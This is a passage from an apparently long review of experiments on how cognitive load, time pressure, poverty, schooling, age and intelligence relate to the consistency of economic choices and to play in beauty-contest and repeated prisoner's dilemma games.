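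The results are more informative than these figures suggest, because the students with the longer number scored slightly higher on the CCEI. After controls, their advantage was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.015, so the load is unlikely to have lowered the CCEI by more than about 0.014. Any harm from the load was therefore probably no larger than the CCEI difference of about 0.015 associated with one standard deviation on a short matrix test of fluid intelligence.

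### Why a load may leave choices consistent

The students' memory for the numbers suggests that the budget choices took little mental effort. In the eight-digit group, students remembered the whole number after 37 percent of budget choices and 34 percent of button clicks, but after only 9 percent of multiplications.

A simple rule would explain this. Someone who always puts the same number of points in both accounts only has to click where the budget line crosses the diagonal of the graph, and her CCEI will be 1. She doesn't need to remember her earlier choices or compare prices, so she can follow the rule while holding digits in memory.

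The students also had a time limit on the sums but not on the budget choices. Those with the longer number took more time on average, which may have made up for some of the load.

### When load makes choices noisier

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, found instead that mental load mainly made choices less consistent and had little effect on what people preferred. This held in all three of their experiments, which covered risk, delay and strategic choices. The same people chose with and without an n-back task, in which a person follows a stream of items and reports when the current one matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The researchers fitted a model that estimates each person's preferences and random errors separately.

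These results need not conflict with those from Athens. An n-back task requires people to keep updating their memory while they choose, whereas someone remembering a number can repeat it silently or give up. The two studies also measure consistency differently. Small slips on a budget line often cause only a tiny violation of GARP or none. A model of random error compares choices with one particular formula for the person's preferences. When two options are nearly equal in value, even a small error can change which one the person chooses, and the model counts that change as noise.

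*The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (Deck and Jahedi, 2015) suggests that load may change tastes as well. Deck and Jahedi gave people one-digit and eight-digit numbers to remember, using software that Drichoutis and Nayga later borrowed. With the longer number, people did worse at maths, avoided risk more and were less patient about money. They were not less patient about consumption goods and did not choose more unhealthy snacks. Deck and Jahedi's survey of earlier experiments also concludes that load generally makes people more risk-averse and impatient.

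Much of the effect in their experiment came from people whose maths suffered most under the load, as one would expect if a shortage of mental capacity changed their choices. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much each person's maths suffered. Those who did much worse may have stopped trying, which would affect their other answers too. The greater caution could also be random error, because errors look like risk aversion on many tasks.

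### Consistent in each state but not across them

In *A Dual-Process Model of Economic Decision Making*, Stamos, Bruyneel and colleagues (2018) asked whether people contradict themselves more when they choose intuitively or when they deliberate. In the main task, students spent tokens on chocolate, crisps, carrots and raisins at 12 sets of prices on each of two days.

One study of 138 students used hunger to make people rely more on intuition. Some students came hungry to one session and full to the other, while the rest came in the same state both times. In another study, 118 students kept eight letters in mind while choosing. The letters were either all different, which is hard to remember, or all the same, which is easy. These students received the food from one of their choices.

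The researchers computed the CCEI for each session and for mixed sets of 12 choices, six from each session, so that the mixed sets had no more chances for contradiction than a single session.

| State in the two sessions | CCEI, one session | CCEI, other session | CCEI, sessions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then full (or the reverse) | 0.972 (hungry) | 0.966 (full) | 0.930 |
| Full both times | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
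| Hungry both times | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Hard letters, then easy (or the reverse) | 0.937 (hard) | 0.941 (easy) | 0.913 |
| Easy letters both times | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.931 |
| Hard letters both times | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.939 |

Neither hunger nor having to remember harder letters made students significantly less consistent within a session. They were less consistent only when the researchers pooled choices from sessions in two different states, because students bought more chocolate and crisps when they were hungry or had the harder letters.

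Random error is a poor explanation for this change in diet. Students already bought more chocolate and crisps than carrots and raisins when they were full or had the easy letters. Random choices should have narrowed this gap, but it widened. Load therefore seems to have changed what these students wanted, contrary to what Deck and Jahedi found for snacks.

Stamos and colleagues describe the extra contradictions between states as wasted money. That seems too harsh for hunger, since people need different things when hungry and when full. Remembering letters gives no such reason to want different food, so the second study is better evidence of incoherence, though it is statistically weaker. Combining choices from different sessions lowered the CCEI by 0.025 for students who switched between hard and easy letters and by 0.009 for the others (p = 0.037 for the difference).

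### Time pressure

A time limit stops people from making up for difficulty by taking longer. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp gave 43 current and former students in Basel 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with two seconds. The participants chose the riskier gamble 40 percent of the time with the two-second limit, up from 36 percent with the longer one.

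People in a hurry could take the riskier gamble more often because they like risk more or because their choices become more random, which moves them towards 50 percent. A greater taste for risk should have this effect whether the riskier gamble is a good bet or a bad one. But when one gamble was much better than the other, people in a hurry took the riskier one more often if it was a bad bet and less often if it was a good one, as they would if they were making more errors.

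To measure this, Olschewski and Rieskamp assumed that a person values each gamble by its average payoff plus or minus an amount for its riskiness. The probability of choosing the better gamble is then:

P = Φ(difference in value ÷ θ)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the result into a probability, and θ is the amount of noise. Time pressure raised θ from 0.15 to 0.32 but did not change the taste for risk. If two gambles differ in value by 0.15 on the model's scale, the chance of picking the better one therefore falls from 84 to 68 percent.

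A second experiment with 60 students provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model. It included pairs in which one gamble stochastically dominated the other, so taking the worse one was an error. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, students took it 3.3 percent of the time without time pressure and 9.7 percent with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, they took it 16.8 percent of the time without time pressure and 22.5 percent with it.

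People in a hurry may also turn to simpler rules. Olschewski and Rieskamp tested for the use of rules such as comparing the worst outcomes of the two gambles, and looking at the next outcomes only if the worst ones are nearly equal. In the first experiment, the estimated share of people using such rules rose from 4 to 23 percent under time pressure. In the second, it rose from 21 to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically reliable. Time pressure increased noise even after the model allowed for these rules.

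Unlike an even split between two accounts, this type of rule can make a person incoherent. Suppose someone ignores differences of less than 3 between the worst outcomes, and chooses among three gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs:

| Gamble | Worst payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 12 | 40 |
| C | 14 | 30 |

She takes A over B and B over C because the worst payoffs in each pair are close, so she chooses by the best payoffs. But she takes C over A because their worst payoffs differ by 4. Her choices form a cycle even though she never makes a random error. Whether simplifying a decision preserves coherence therefore depends on the rule used to simplify it.

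### Sleepiness, alcohol and ego depletion

Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2017) used the time of day to make people sleepy. According to Drichoutis and Nayga, the team recruited young adults who were clearly morning or evening types and randomly assigned them to sessions at a good or bad time of day for their type. People tested at a bad time reported being much sleepier and took more risks in the budget task, but they obeyed GARP just as well as the others. The team did not check whether the sleepy participants had trouble reasoning, so their thinking may have been only slightly impaired.

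Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013) ran budget and lottery experiments in a bar and measured participants' blood alcohol. In *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, they report that people well above the legal driving limit satisfied both GARP and the independence axiom about as often as sober people. The comparison was not randomised, because participants chose how much to drink. People who can drink a lot and still volunteer for an economics experiment may be unusually good at functioning while drunk.

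According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Gerhardt, Schildberg-Hörisch and Willrodt (2017), in *Does self-control depletion affect risk attitudes?*, gave participants a standard task meant to deplete self-control and then measured their attitudes to risk with detailed price lists. Checks indicated that the task had worked, but the researchers found no systematic support for three economic theories that link self-control to risk-taking.

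The theory of depletion is in doubt. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported an attempt by 23 laboratories to reproduce the basic effect with more than 2,000 people. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues reported an effect of 0.06 standard deviations from 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. If tasks meant to deplete self-control barely reduce it, an experiment that finds no change in people's choices after such a task is poor evidence that self-control doesn't affect those choices.

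### Scarcity

Poverty could impair thinking for longer than a memory task does. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan, Shafir and Zhao (2013) argue that money worries take up mental capacity that people need for other things. They tested 464 sugar cane farmers in India, who solved about 25 percent more of Raven's matrices after harvest than they had shortly before it, when money was short. In a related experiment, American shoppers took tests after thinking about how they would pay for a car repair. Poorer shoppers did worse when the repair was expensive than when it was cheap, while richer shoppers did equally well in both cases.

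These tests measured reasoning and attention, but not the consistency of choices. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) measured both reasoning and choices in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned low-income Americans to complete an online survey just before or just after payday. The two groups had different amounts of cash but did equally well on cognitive tests, and did not differ in willingness to take risks or quality of decisions.

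Before payday, people appeared more present-biased when choosing between sooner and later payments, but not when deciding when to do a tedious task. This suggests that they were short of cash rather than self-control, because a cash shortage is a reason to want money sooner but not to postpone work.

The payday study is the better test of whether scarcity causes incoherent choices, because it assigned people at random and recorded their decisions. But it doesn't refute the Indian results. A harvest brings in a large part of a farmer's yearly income, while payday comes every few weeks and people can plan for it, so months of hardship before a harvest might be harmful even if a few lean days before payday are not.

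### Schooling and higher stakes

People who have to remember eight digits while making a choice can still use what they have already learned, such as the fact that the cheaper account is the better buy or a habit of splitting things evenly. Higher ability may help people mainly by making it easier to learn such rules over many years. Experiments with a brief memory load can show whether people need spare memory at the moment of choice, but researchers need to study lasting changes in ability to detect this slower benefit.

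In *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, Kim, Choi, Kim and Pop-Eleches (2018) studied a programme in Malawi that paid for a year of secondary education for randomly chosen girls. Fewer of them missed school or dropped out, and they did better in a national examination. Four years later, their choices in budget experiments were more consistent than those of girls outside the programme.

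The difference remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive skills and personality, which suggests that schooling also improves consistency in ways other than raising test scores. But these controls are incomplete, as they were for the decision battery. The programme also gave families money, which may have helped the girls in other ways.

In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) found no such benefit in England, which raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972. The change applied to children born from September 1957. The researchers compared about 2,700 people born shortly before or after that date, who made 25 choices under risk for real money. The reform had increased people's education, qualifications and incomes, but had no detectable effect on the quality of their decisions decades later.

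Many pupils would have stayed at school until 16 anyway, so comparing whole age groups understates any effect on those the law kept there. If the law kept one pupil in four at school and raised those pupils' CCEI by 0.04, the average for the age group would rise by 0.01. The two studies may also both be right, because the Malawian programme helped girls stay in school in a country where many drop out, while the English reform added a year for teenagers who had already had about ten years of schooling.

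People might also reason badly in experiments because too little depends on the answer. *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students solved CRT problems and three other kinds of problem, including one that tests for anchoring. Some could earn more than a month's income for a good answer, about 100 times the usual payment. They spent about 40 percent longer on the problems, but their answers improved slightly or not at all.

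The extra time the students spent shows that they cared about the money, so laziness can't be the main reason for their mistakes. The result fits Stanovich's account of people who lack the rule they need or don't notice that their first answer is wrong. Such people may spend the extra time becoming more confident in that answer.

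## Choice consistency from childhood to old age

Age has a far larger and more lasting effect on reasoning ability than having to remember a number does. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, rises during childhood and falls by an average of nearly two standard deviations between the ages of 20 and 70. If consistent choice depends on this ability, it should improve in childhood and decline in later life. But researchers cannot assign age at random, and older people also differ from younger ones in experience, health and schooling.

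### Children choosing crisps and juice

Harbaugh and colleagues gave their 11 menus of crisps and juice to 31 children aged about seven, 42 aged about eleven and 55 economics undergraduates in Oregon. Each menu listed three to seven bundles, so the children didn't have to work out what they could afford. They had to think for 30 seconds before circling the bundle they liked best, and later took home their choice from one of the menus.

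| Group | Choices involved in a GARP violation, out of 11 | People with no violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Eleven-year-olds | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The last row shows a computer's random choices, weighted towards the bundles that participants picked most often. Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than the computer. Nearly all the improvement came between ages seven and eleven, although the undergraduates were a more select group as well as older. The test may have been too easy to show later progress, since most people in both older groups passed it.

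The timing roughly matches the development of transitive reasoning. Between the ages of about seven and nine, children learn to answer questions such as "If Ted is older than Bill, and Bill is older than Jim, who is older, Ted or Jim?" But Harbaugh and colleagues point out that a child could fail such puzzles and still make transitive choices.

Harbaugh and colleagues had maths scores for 37 of the eleven-year-olds. Pupils with higher scores made slightly fewer violations, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that eleven-year-olds with below-average mathematical ability choose as rationally as adults of above-average intelligence, but the sample is too small to support that. Their regression implies a correlation of about −0.12 between maths scores and violations, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.43 to 0.21, so the true link could be moderately strong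 or absent.

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, had children aged 5 to 11 choose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries, and ways of sharing with another child. Improvements in transitive reasoning and attention control could not fully explain how consistency developed. Consistency was also related to how well children knew their own preferences, and this knowledge developed at different rates for toys, sharing and lotteries. A child who knows which toys she likes will almost automatically choose consistently among them, so this finding partly restates what needs explaining. Still, people can become more coherent by finding out what they want, without getting better at reasoning.

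### Teenagers in El Salvador

A much larger study shows how badly a simple test of consistency can go. Gonzales and Gaviria (2025), in *Inconsistent Choices Among Adolescents in El Salvador*, gave 2,248 students at 12 state schools two illustrated price lists with six hypothetical choices each. Each choice in the first list was between $10 tomorrow and an amount from $10 to $20 a week later. Students counted as inconsistent if they chose the later payment and then switched back to the $10 when the later payment was larger. The second list offered pairs of lotteries. In its first and last rows, both options paid a certain amount, so students who chose the smaller amount also counted as inconsistent.

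Forty-five percent of the Salvadoran students were inconsistent on the delay list and 57 percent on the risk list. Only 27 percent were consistent on both. About 15 percent of Spanish students who had done the same tasks were inconsistent. Someone flipping a coin would be consistent on the delay list only 11 percent of the time and on the risk list 8 percent, so the Salvadorans were not all guessing. Gonzales and Gaviria suspect that differences in the quality of education or in motivation explain the gap, but they could not tell which mattered more.

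Inconsistency on the risk list was about 3 percentage points lower with each additional year of school, but inconsistency on the delay list did not differ significantly. Ability also predicted consistency better for risk than for delay. Students with the lowest score on a test of probability judgement had a predicted 70 percent chance of being inconsistent about risk, compared with 38 percent for those with the highest. The same test predicted consistency about delay more weakly. A combined score from a version of the CRT for teenagers and three financial maths questions predicted consistency about risk but not delay.

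Nine months later, 1,322 students took the tests again. Of those who had been consistent about delay the first time, 68 percent were consistent the second time, compared with 55 percent of those who had been inconsistent. On the risk list, the figures were 64 and 36 percent. A student's result on the delay list is therefore a poor predictor of her next result, and this unreliability could hide a real improvement with age or link with ability.

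### Inconsistency in later life

In Choi and colleagues' Dutch experiment, the largest gap in consistency was between older and younger adults. In *Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages* (Kariv and Silverman, 2015), two members of that team repeated the experiment with more than 4,000 people from another Dutch panel. Consistency was significantly lower from age 63.

Kariv and Silverman tested three explanations for why older people's choices were less consistent, including difficulty using the screen and poor health. To measure difficulty with the screen, they also asked participants to select particular allocations. Older people had more trouble doing this, but the trouble was not strongly related to violations of transitivity. Poor health did not explain the gap either, since older people who rated their health as worse, or found daily activities harder, were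 no less consistent than other older people. However, an internet panel probably misses many older people in the worst health.

The third explanation was general cognitive decline. Older participants did worse on a standard test of ability, but controlling for their scores barely changed the age gap. Kariv and Silverman conclude that the decline in decision-making is a distinct phenomenon. A rough calculation shows why this is surprising. In the first Dutch experiment, consistency correlated with the CRT at 0.193 and the CCEI had a standard deviation of about 0.13. If ageing worked like differences between people, a fall of two standard deviations in ability would lower the CCEI by:

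2 × 0.193 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05

That is almost exactly the gap between older and younger adults in that experiment. The match may be a coincidence, since the CRT is not a pure test of fluid intelligence. But it means general decline is large enough to be a serious possible explanation, and Kariv and Silverman controlled for only one imperfect measure of it.

Agnieszka Tymula and colleagues (2013) measured decision noise more directly, by giving people each problem four times. They recruited 135 healthy adolescents, young adults, people in midlife, and people aged 65 to 90. Each person made 320 choices, with as much as $125 at stake. As the Yale Daily News reported, the oldest group chose less consistently than younger adults. They were also more cautious about gains and took more risks with losses.

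According to Time's *Why Older People Tend to Be Poor Decisionmakers*, the oldest participants were inconsistent even when one option was obviously better, so they were not just switching harmlessly between gambles that were about equally good. Differences in mathematical skill did not explain the inconsistency. This is good evidence that choices are noisier in old age, but weaker evidence that tastes are different, since noise can look like an attitude to risk, as it does on price lists. With about 34 people in each group, the study is also too small to show when the change begins.

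Chung, Tymula and Glimcher (2017), in *The Reduction of Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Gray Matter Volume Correlates with Loss*, looked for a physical cause by scanning the brains of healthy people over 65 and counting their GARP violations. All of them scored between 26 and 30 out of 30 on a common screening test for dementia. People with less grey matter in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the side of the front of the brain, were less consistent, but the older people in the group were no less consistent than the younger ones.

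This could explain why people of the same age differ so much, but it does not show that losing grey matter makes people inconsistent. The researchers scanned people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so some may have had less grey matter all their lives. They also searched the whole brain for a correlation, and the strongest correlation found this way is usually weaker in new participants.

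### Simple and complex choices

The age gap may depend on how hard the choices are. In *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2019), older adults were about as consistent as younger ones when bundles contained two goods, but less consistent when they contained three. Working memory and IQ scores were related to consistency only when bundles contained three goods.

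An earlier version, *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle*, adds that older adults relied more on simple rules, which helped them stay consistent when choices involved two goods. This fits the experiment in Athens, where remembering eight digits did not make people less consistent when they divided points between two accounts.

There is also a mathematical reason to test more than two goods. With two goods and straight budget lines, anyone whose choices form a long cycle must also contradict herself on some pair of budgets. With three goods, every pair of choices can be consistent even though the whole set is not. The standard two-account experiment therefore does not test whether people whose choices are consistent in every pair are also consistent across longer chains of comparisons.

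Other research on complexity is divided. A University of Basel (2015) summary describes experiments in which people learned about gambles by sampling their payoffs. Younger and older adults searched and chose similarly when there were two gambles, but differed in a study of 84 people that offered up to eight gambles. By contrast, Badham and Hamilton, in *Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults*, varied how much information people saw about politicians, foods and medicines, and found much the same age differences in simple and complex choices. Badham and Hamilton compared choices with preferences people had stated beforehand, while Brocas and colleagues compared choices with one another. More information may make it harder to rank options consistently without making it harder to recognise a politician one agrees with.

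### Whether experience makes up for slower reasoning

Older people have had decades of practice at the decisions they make outside the laboratory. Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson (2009) examined ten kinds of borrowing and found that middle-aged Americans paid lower interest rates and fewer fees than younger or older ones, with borrowers doing best at about age 53. The researchers suggest that experience builds up quickly at first and then more slowly, while reasoning ability declines steadily. If so, decisions would improve until the experience gained each year no longer made up for that year's decline in reasoning.

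People who borrow at 75 may differ from other people of that age, for example by being short of money. The measure is also a poor test of coherence, because someone can pay too much for a loan without making inconsistent choices.

Li, Baldassi, Johnson and Weber (2013) tested the role of knowledge more directly. Their older participants had lower fluid intelligence than the younger ones but higher crystallized intelligence, and did as well or better on measures of patience, loss aversion, financial literacy and understanding of debt. Greater knowledge appeared to offset slower reasoning on all of these except loss aversion. The National Endowment for Financial Education, an American charity, funded related research comparing people's abilities with their credit scores and reached the same optimistic conclusion in *Age of Wisdom*.

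But two of the four measures are tests of knowledge, so it is unsurprising that knowledge helped. Patience may be a matter of taste. Knowledge can also fade. *Aging and Financial Decision Making* links falling cognition in older Americans to falling numeracy and financial knowledge. Their confidence in managing their own money did not fall with their cognition, although they became more likely to get help.

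Better evidence that age can improve coherence comes from three studies of choices among hypothetical supermarket discount cards. Someone with a stable ranking who chooses card A over card B would not switch to B when a third card, C, is added. Psychologists found such switches among college students but not among older adults.

Older people may have avoided these reversals because they know more about shopping. *The Attraction Effect in Decision Making*, a commentary on this research, suggests instead that older people may put less effort into comparing the options, so an extra card is less likely to influence them. In that case, worse reasoning would make choices more coherent. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering older people choices they have no experience with. If experience protects them, the reversals should return.

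Older people do not always do worse, even on unfamiliar tasks. *Aging and decision making* (2005) reports that healthy people averaging 82 years old decided much like students averaging 20. The tasks covered confidence, uncertainty, strategic thinking and the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. The researchers chose neurologically healthy people, so the result is weak evidence about typical 82-year-olds.

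### Age, year of birth and schooling

Most of these studies compared people of different ages at one time, so the age groups differed in when they were born as well as in how old they were. The 75-year-olds, born fifty years before the 25-year-olds, may have spent fewer years at school, eaten worse as children or had less practice with tests.

If consistency never changed with age but average CCEI rose by 0.01 with each later decade of birth, a cross-section would still show 75-year-olds scoring 0.05 below 25-year-olds, a gap about as large as the Dutch one. Kariv and Silverman report no evidence of such a cohort effect, but they checked mainly whether older people could use the screen, which cannot rule out differences in schooling or childhood health. The English reform gives some reason to doubt that schooling explains the whole gap, since an extra year of school at 15 had no detectable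 effect on decisions decades later.

Cross-sectional data can also hide a decline with age, because they mix the effects of age and generation. If older people grew up with stricter budgeting habits, these might make up for worse reasoning, and today's young adults would not have the same protection when they grow old.

Following the same people over time removes differences in year of birth, but participants get used to the tests, and those who decline most are the most likely to drop out. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* describes 420 people without dementia who had taken yearly cognitive tests for an average of five and a half years. Those whose scores had fallen faster did worse on a later test of decision-making, even after the researchers controlled for age, education and starting ability.

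This is stronger evidence than a comparison of old and young, because it uses each person's own change in ability. However, the researchers compared that change with a single decision score, so they did not observe anyone's decisions getting worse. The rate of change also varied widely, and if it followed a bell curve, about three people in ten did not decline. Tymula told Discover that she would ideally follow a very large group throughout their lives to find out when decision-making changes and who is most at risk.

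## Cognitive ability in strategic games

A person in a budget experiment needs to know only the prices and what she likes, but in a game her earnings also depend on what other people do, so she has to predict their choices. Cognitive ability may therefore help her in ways that have little to do with how coherent her preferences are, such as forming more accurate beliefs about the other players or making fewer mistakes in carrying out her plan.

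### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that most other readers picked.

The theory of level-k reasoning explains people's guesses by how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and if they guess at random, they average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, so she guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33, so she guesses 22. A player at level *k* guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which gets closer to 0 with every step. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing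 only her own guess.

Guessing 0 is correct against perfect reasoners but a mistake against ordinary players. In the first round of Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, two-thirds of the average was 24.49, according to ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*. A level-2 player would have missed this target by about 2 and a level-1 player by about 9. Someone who guessed 0 would have missed by about 24, almost as much as a level-0 player who guessed 50.

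A high guess doesn't show that a person's preferences are incoherent, either. All the players want the prize, and any guess up to about 67 makes sense if the others guess high enough. The game therefore mainly tests people's beliefs about each other.

### Whether abler players make better guesses

In *Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest*, Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues (2009) found that people with higher cognitive ability guessed closer to 0. Their 656 participants took a test of analogies, number series and logical series, and competed for a single prize. Most people guess well above the target, so a somewhat lower guess is usually better. But the result doesn't show whether the higher-ability participants predicted the others well or just reasoned further towards 0.

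In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students in Arizona a 60-item Raven's test and divided each session into a top and a bottom half by score. The students then played ten rounds of a guessing game in fixed groups of three. In each round, the student whose guess was closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6. Some groups contained only high scorers or only low scorers, while others were mixed. All the students knew which half they and their opponents were in, and they saw everyone's guesses after each round.

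In the first round, high scorers guessed 42.9 on average and low scorers 43.6. The difference is not significant (p = 0.626), and the p-value implies that high scorers' guesses were probably no more than about 3.5 lower. Differences appeared as the students learned, and by the last round the average guess was 4.3 in groups of high scorers and 8.2 in groups of low scorers. The table shows how often groups reached the equilibrium, or came close to it, in the last two rounds.

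| Group | All three guessed 0 | Average guess of 2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Three high scorers | 29% | 54% |
| Mixed | 15% | 37% |
| Three low scorers | 13% | 31% |

*On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest* reports the opposite pattern among 166 undergraduates in Florida. Students with higher CRT scores guessed lower in the first round, but learning mattered more than ability in later rounds. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. In a smaller experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, CRT scores predicted guesses but Raven's scores did not. Working out two-thirds of 50 is more like solving a CRT problem than completing a visual pattern, as Raven's test requires.

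The mixed groups in Arizona provide the best evidence that ability improves prediction. High scorers in these groups guessed only 0.4 lower than low scorers on average, yet they earned $3.56 more over ten rounds (about $21.80 compared with $18.20). Guessing slightly lower can't explain that difference, so they must have been better at judging where the target would be in each round.

Gill and Prowse also fitted a level-k model in which level-0 players copy the group's average from the previous round and level-1 players choose the best reply to that. High scorers reasoned at higher levels than low scorers. Their average level was also higher when their opponents were more able, which makes sense if they expected those opponents to think further ahead. Low scorers did not adjust to their opponents. Compared with always playing at the most profitable level, high scorers lost about $4.60 over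 the experiment, whether they played one another or in mixed groups. Low scorers lost $5.75 against one another and $7.75 in mixed groups. These figures depend on the model, and Gill and Prowse acknowledge that other models might fit the guesses equally well.

Among the 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also guessed closer to equilibrium and earned more. The effect of cognitive ability on guesses was about 75 percent larger than that of personality.

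Experiments with chess players show how much people's play can depend on what they expect of others. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot grow. A player who expects her opponent to reason perfectly should end the game at once. As Gill and Prowse recount, 69 percent of first movers at international chess tournaments did so in an experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff, only 4 percent did, and none of the grandmasters. Grandmasters can presumably do the reasoning in either case, so their choice to pass doesn't indicate a lack of ability.

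### Children's strategic thinking

Predicting other people may also take a social skill that intelligence tests don't measure. In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, Fé, Gill and Prowse (2022) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, by having more than 700 children play several games. Theory of mind and cognitive ability both predicted the level at which a child reasoned, and older children took account of how able their opponent was. In a gift-exchange game, theory of mind predicted whether children responded to the other player's intentions, but cognitive ability did not.

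The researchers also used data from a British study that has followed people since birth. Children with better theory of mind or higher cognitive ability went on to have better social skills, more education and fewer children in young adulthood. This analysis did not involve the games, so it can't show that strategic thinking caused any of these outcomes.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Cognitive ability may also help people maintain a profitable arrangement. Researchers study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) uses the following payoffs.

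| Player's choice | Her payoff if her partner cooperates | Her payoff if her partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever her partner does. In the repeated game, each round has a 75 percent chance of leading to another with the same partner, so a player can expect three more rounds on average. Suppose her partner uses Grim Trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. If she defects now, she gains 2 points but loses 23 in each later round, for an expected total of 69. If her partner always defects, she loses only 13 points by trying to cooperate once. She therefore earns more on average by using Grim Trigger than by always defecting if at least about one partner in six uses it and the rest always defect.

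In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play a game where a player must give up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later. Only the more intelligent groups came to cooperate fully. Intelligence made the most difference in games of this kind.

A second experiment, in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), compared groups sorted by intelligence with mixed ones. The researchers had 214 people in Heidelberg attempt 36 Raven's matrices and return on another day to play up to 42 matches, each with a new partner. They didn't tell the participants how they had formed the groups, and only one guessed that intelligence was involved.

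Intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round. But over the first 20 matches, the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percent more often than the mixed groups, and the low-scoring groups about 22 percent less often. The high-scoring groups' advantage then disappeared, but the low-scoring groups still cooperated less. Mixing high and low scorers raised average earnings, because the low scorers gained more than the high scorers lost.

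### How errors undermine cooperation

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in carrying out a strategy. A player using Tit-for-Tat, for example, cooperates at first and then copies her partner's last move. She has to remember whether she is cooperating or retaliating, update this after each round, and make the matching choice. If she fails to update it correctly, she makes a transition error, which the researchers attribute to limits on reasoning and working memory. If she knows what she should do but makes the wrong choice, she makes an action error, which they attribute to a lack of care.

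A single mistake can lower both players' scores. If two people are playing Tit-for-Tat and one defects by accident, they will take turns defecting and average 31 points a round instead of 48. If they are using Grim Trigger and follow it correctly after the mistake, both will soon be earning 25. Cooperation therefore earns fewer points with partners who make more errors, and the researchers' model predicts that people in such groups will turn to harsher strategies, especially always defecting. The high scorers' behaviour fits this prediction. They were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner had defected when they played in mixed groups than when they played only with each other.

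People are more forgiving when they know that an error isn't their partner's fault, as in experiments where the researchers randomly changed some of the players' choices. Proto and colleagues suggest that punishment seems pointless in such cases because it can't make the partner more careful.

Knowing a partner's test score can reduce cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that when players learned about each other's intelligence, the more intelligent ones placed less trust in less intelligent partners. Adjusting to an opponent's ability helped high scorers earn more in the guessing game, but in repeated interactions it could deprive both players of the gains from cooperation.

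### Whether consistency and intelligence work differently

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues instead sorted people by the consistency of their budget choices. In eight sessions at the University of Nottingham, 256 people solved 12 Raven's matrices and made 25 budget choices. The researchers scored the budget choices with the stricter version of the CCEI that also counts dominated choices. They ranked the 32 people in each session by this score and divided them into four groups of eight. Each group played 30 matches of the prisoner's dilemma only among its own members.

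The researchers compared the most consistent quarter of players with everyone else, as they had planned in advance. The two groups were equally likely to cooperate in the first round, but over the whole session the most consistent quarter cooperated 21 percentage points more often and earned about 5 points more per round. By the end, they were cooperating nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the others.

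The researchers then grouped each player's matches into blocks of five. For each block, they found which of four strategies best fitted her choices and estimated how often she departed from it.

| Estimate | Other players, first half | Other players, second half | Most consistent quarter, first half | Most consistent quarter, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action errors | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 2.4% |
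| Transition errors | 3.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Always defecting | 39% | 40% | 22% | 15% |
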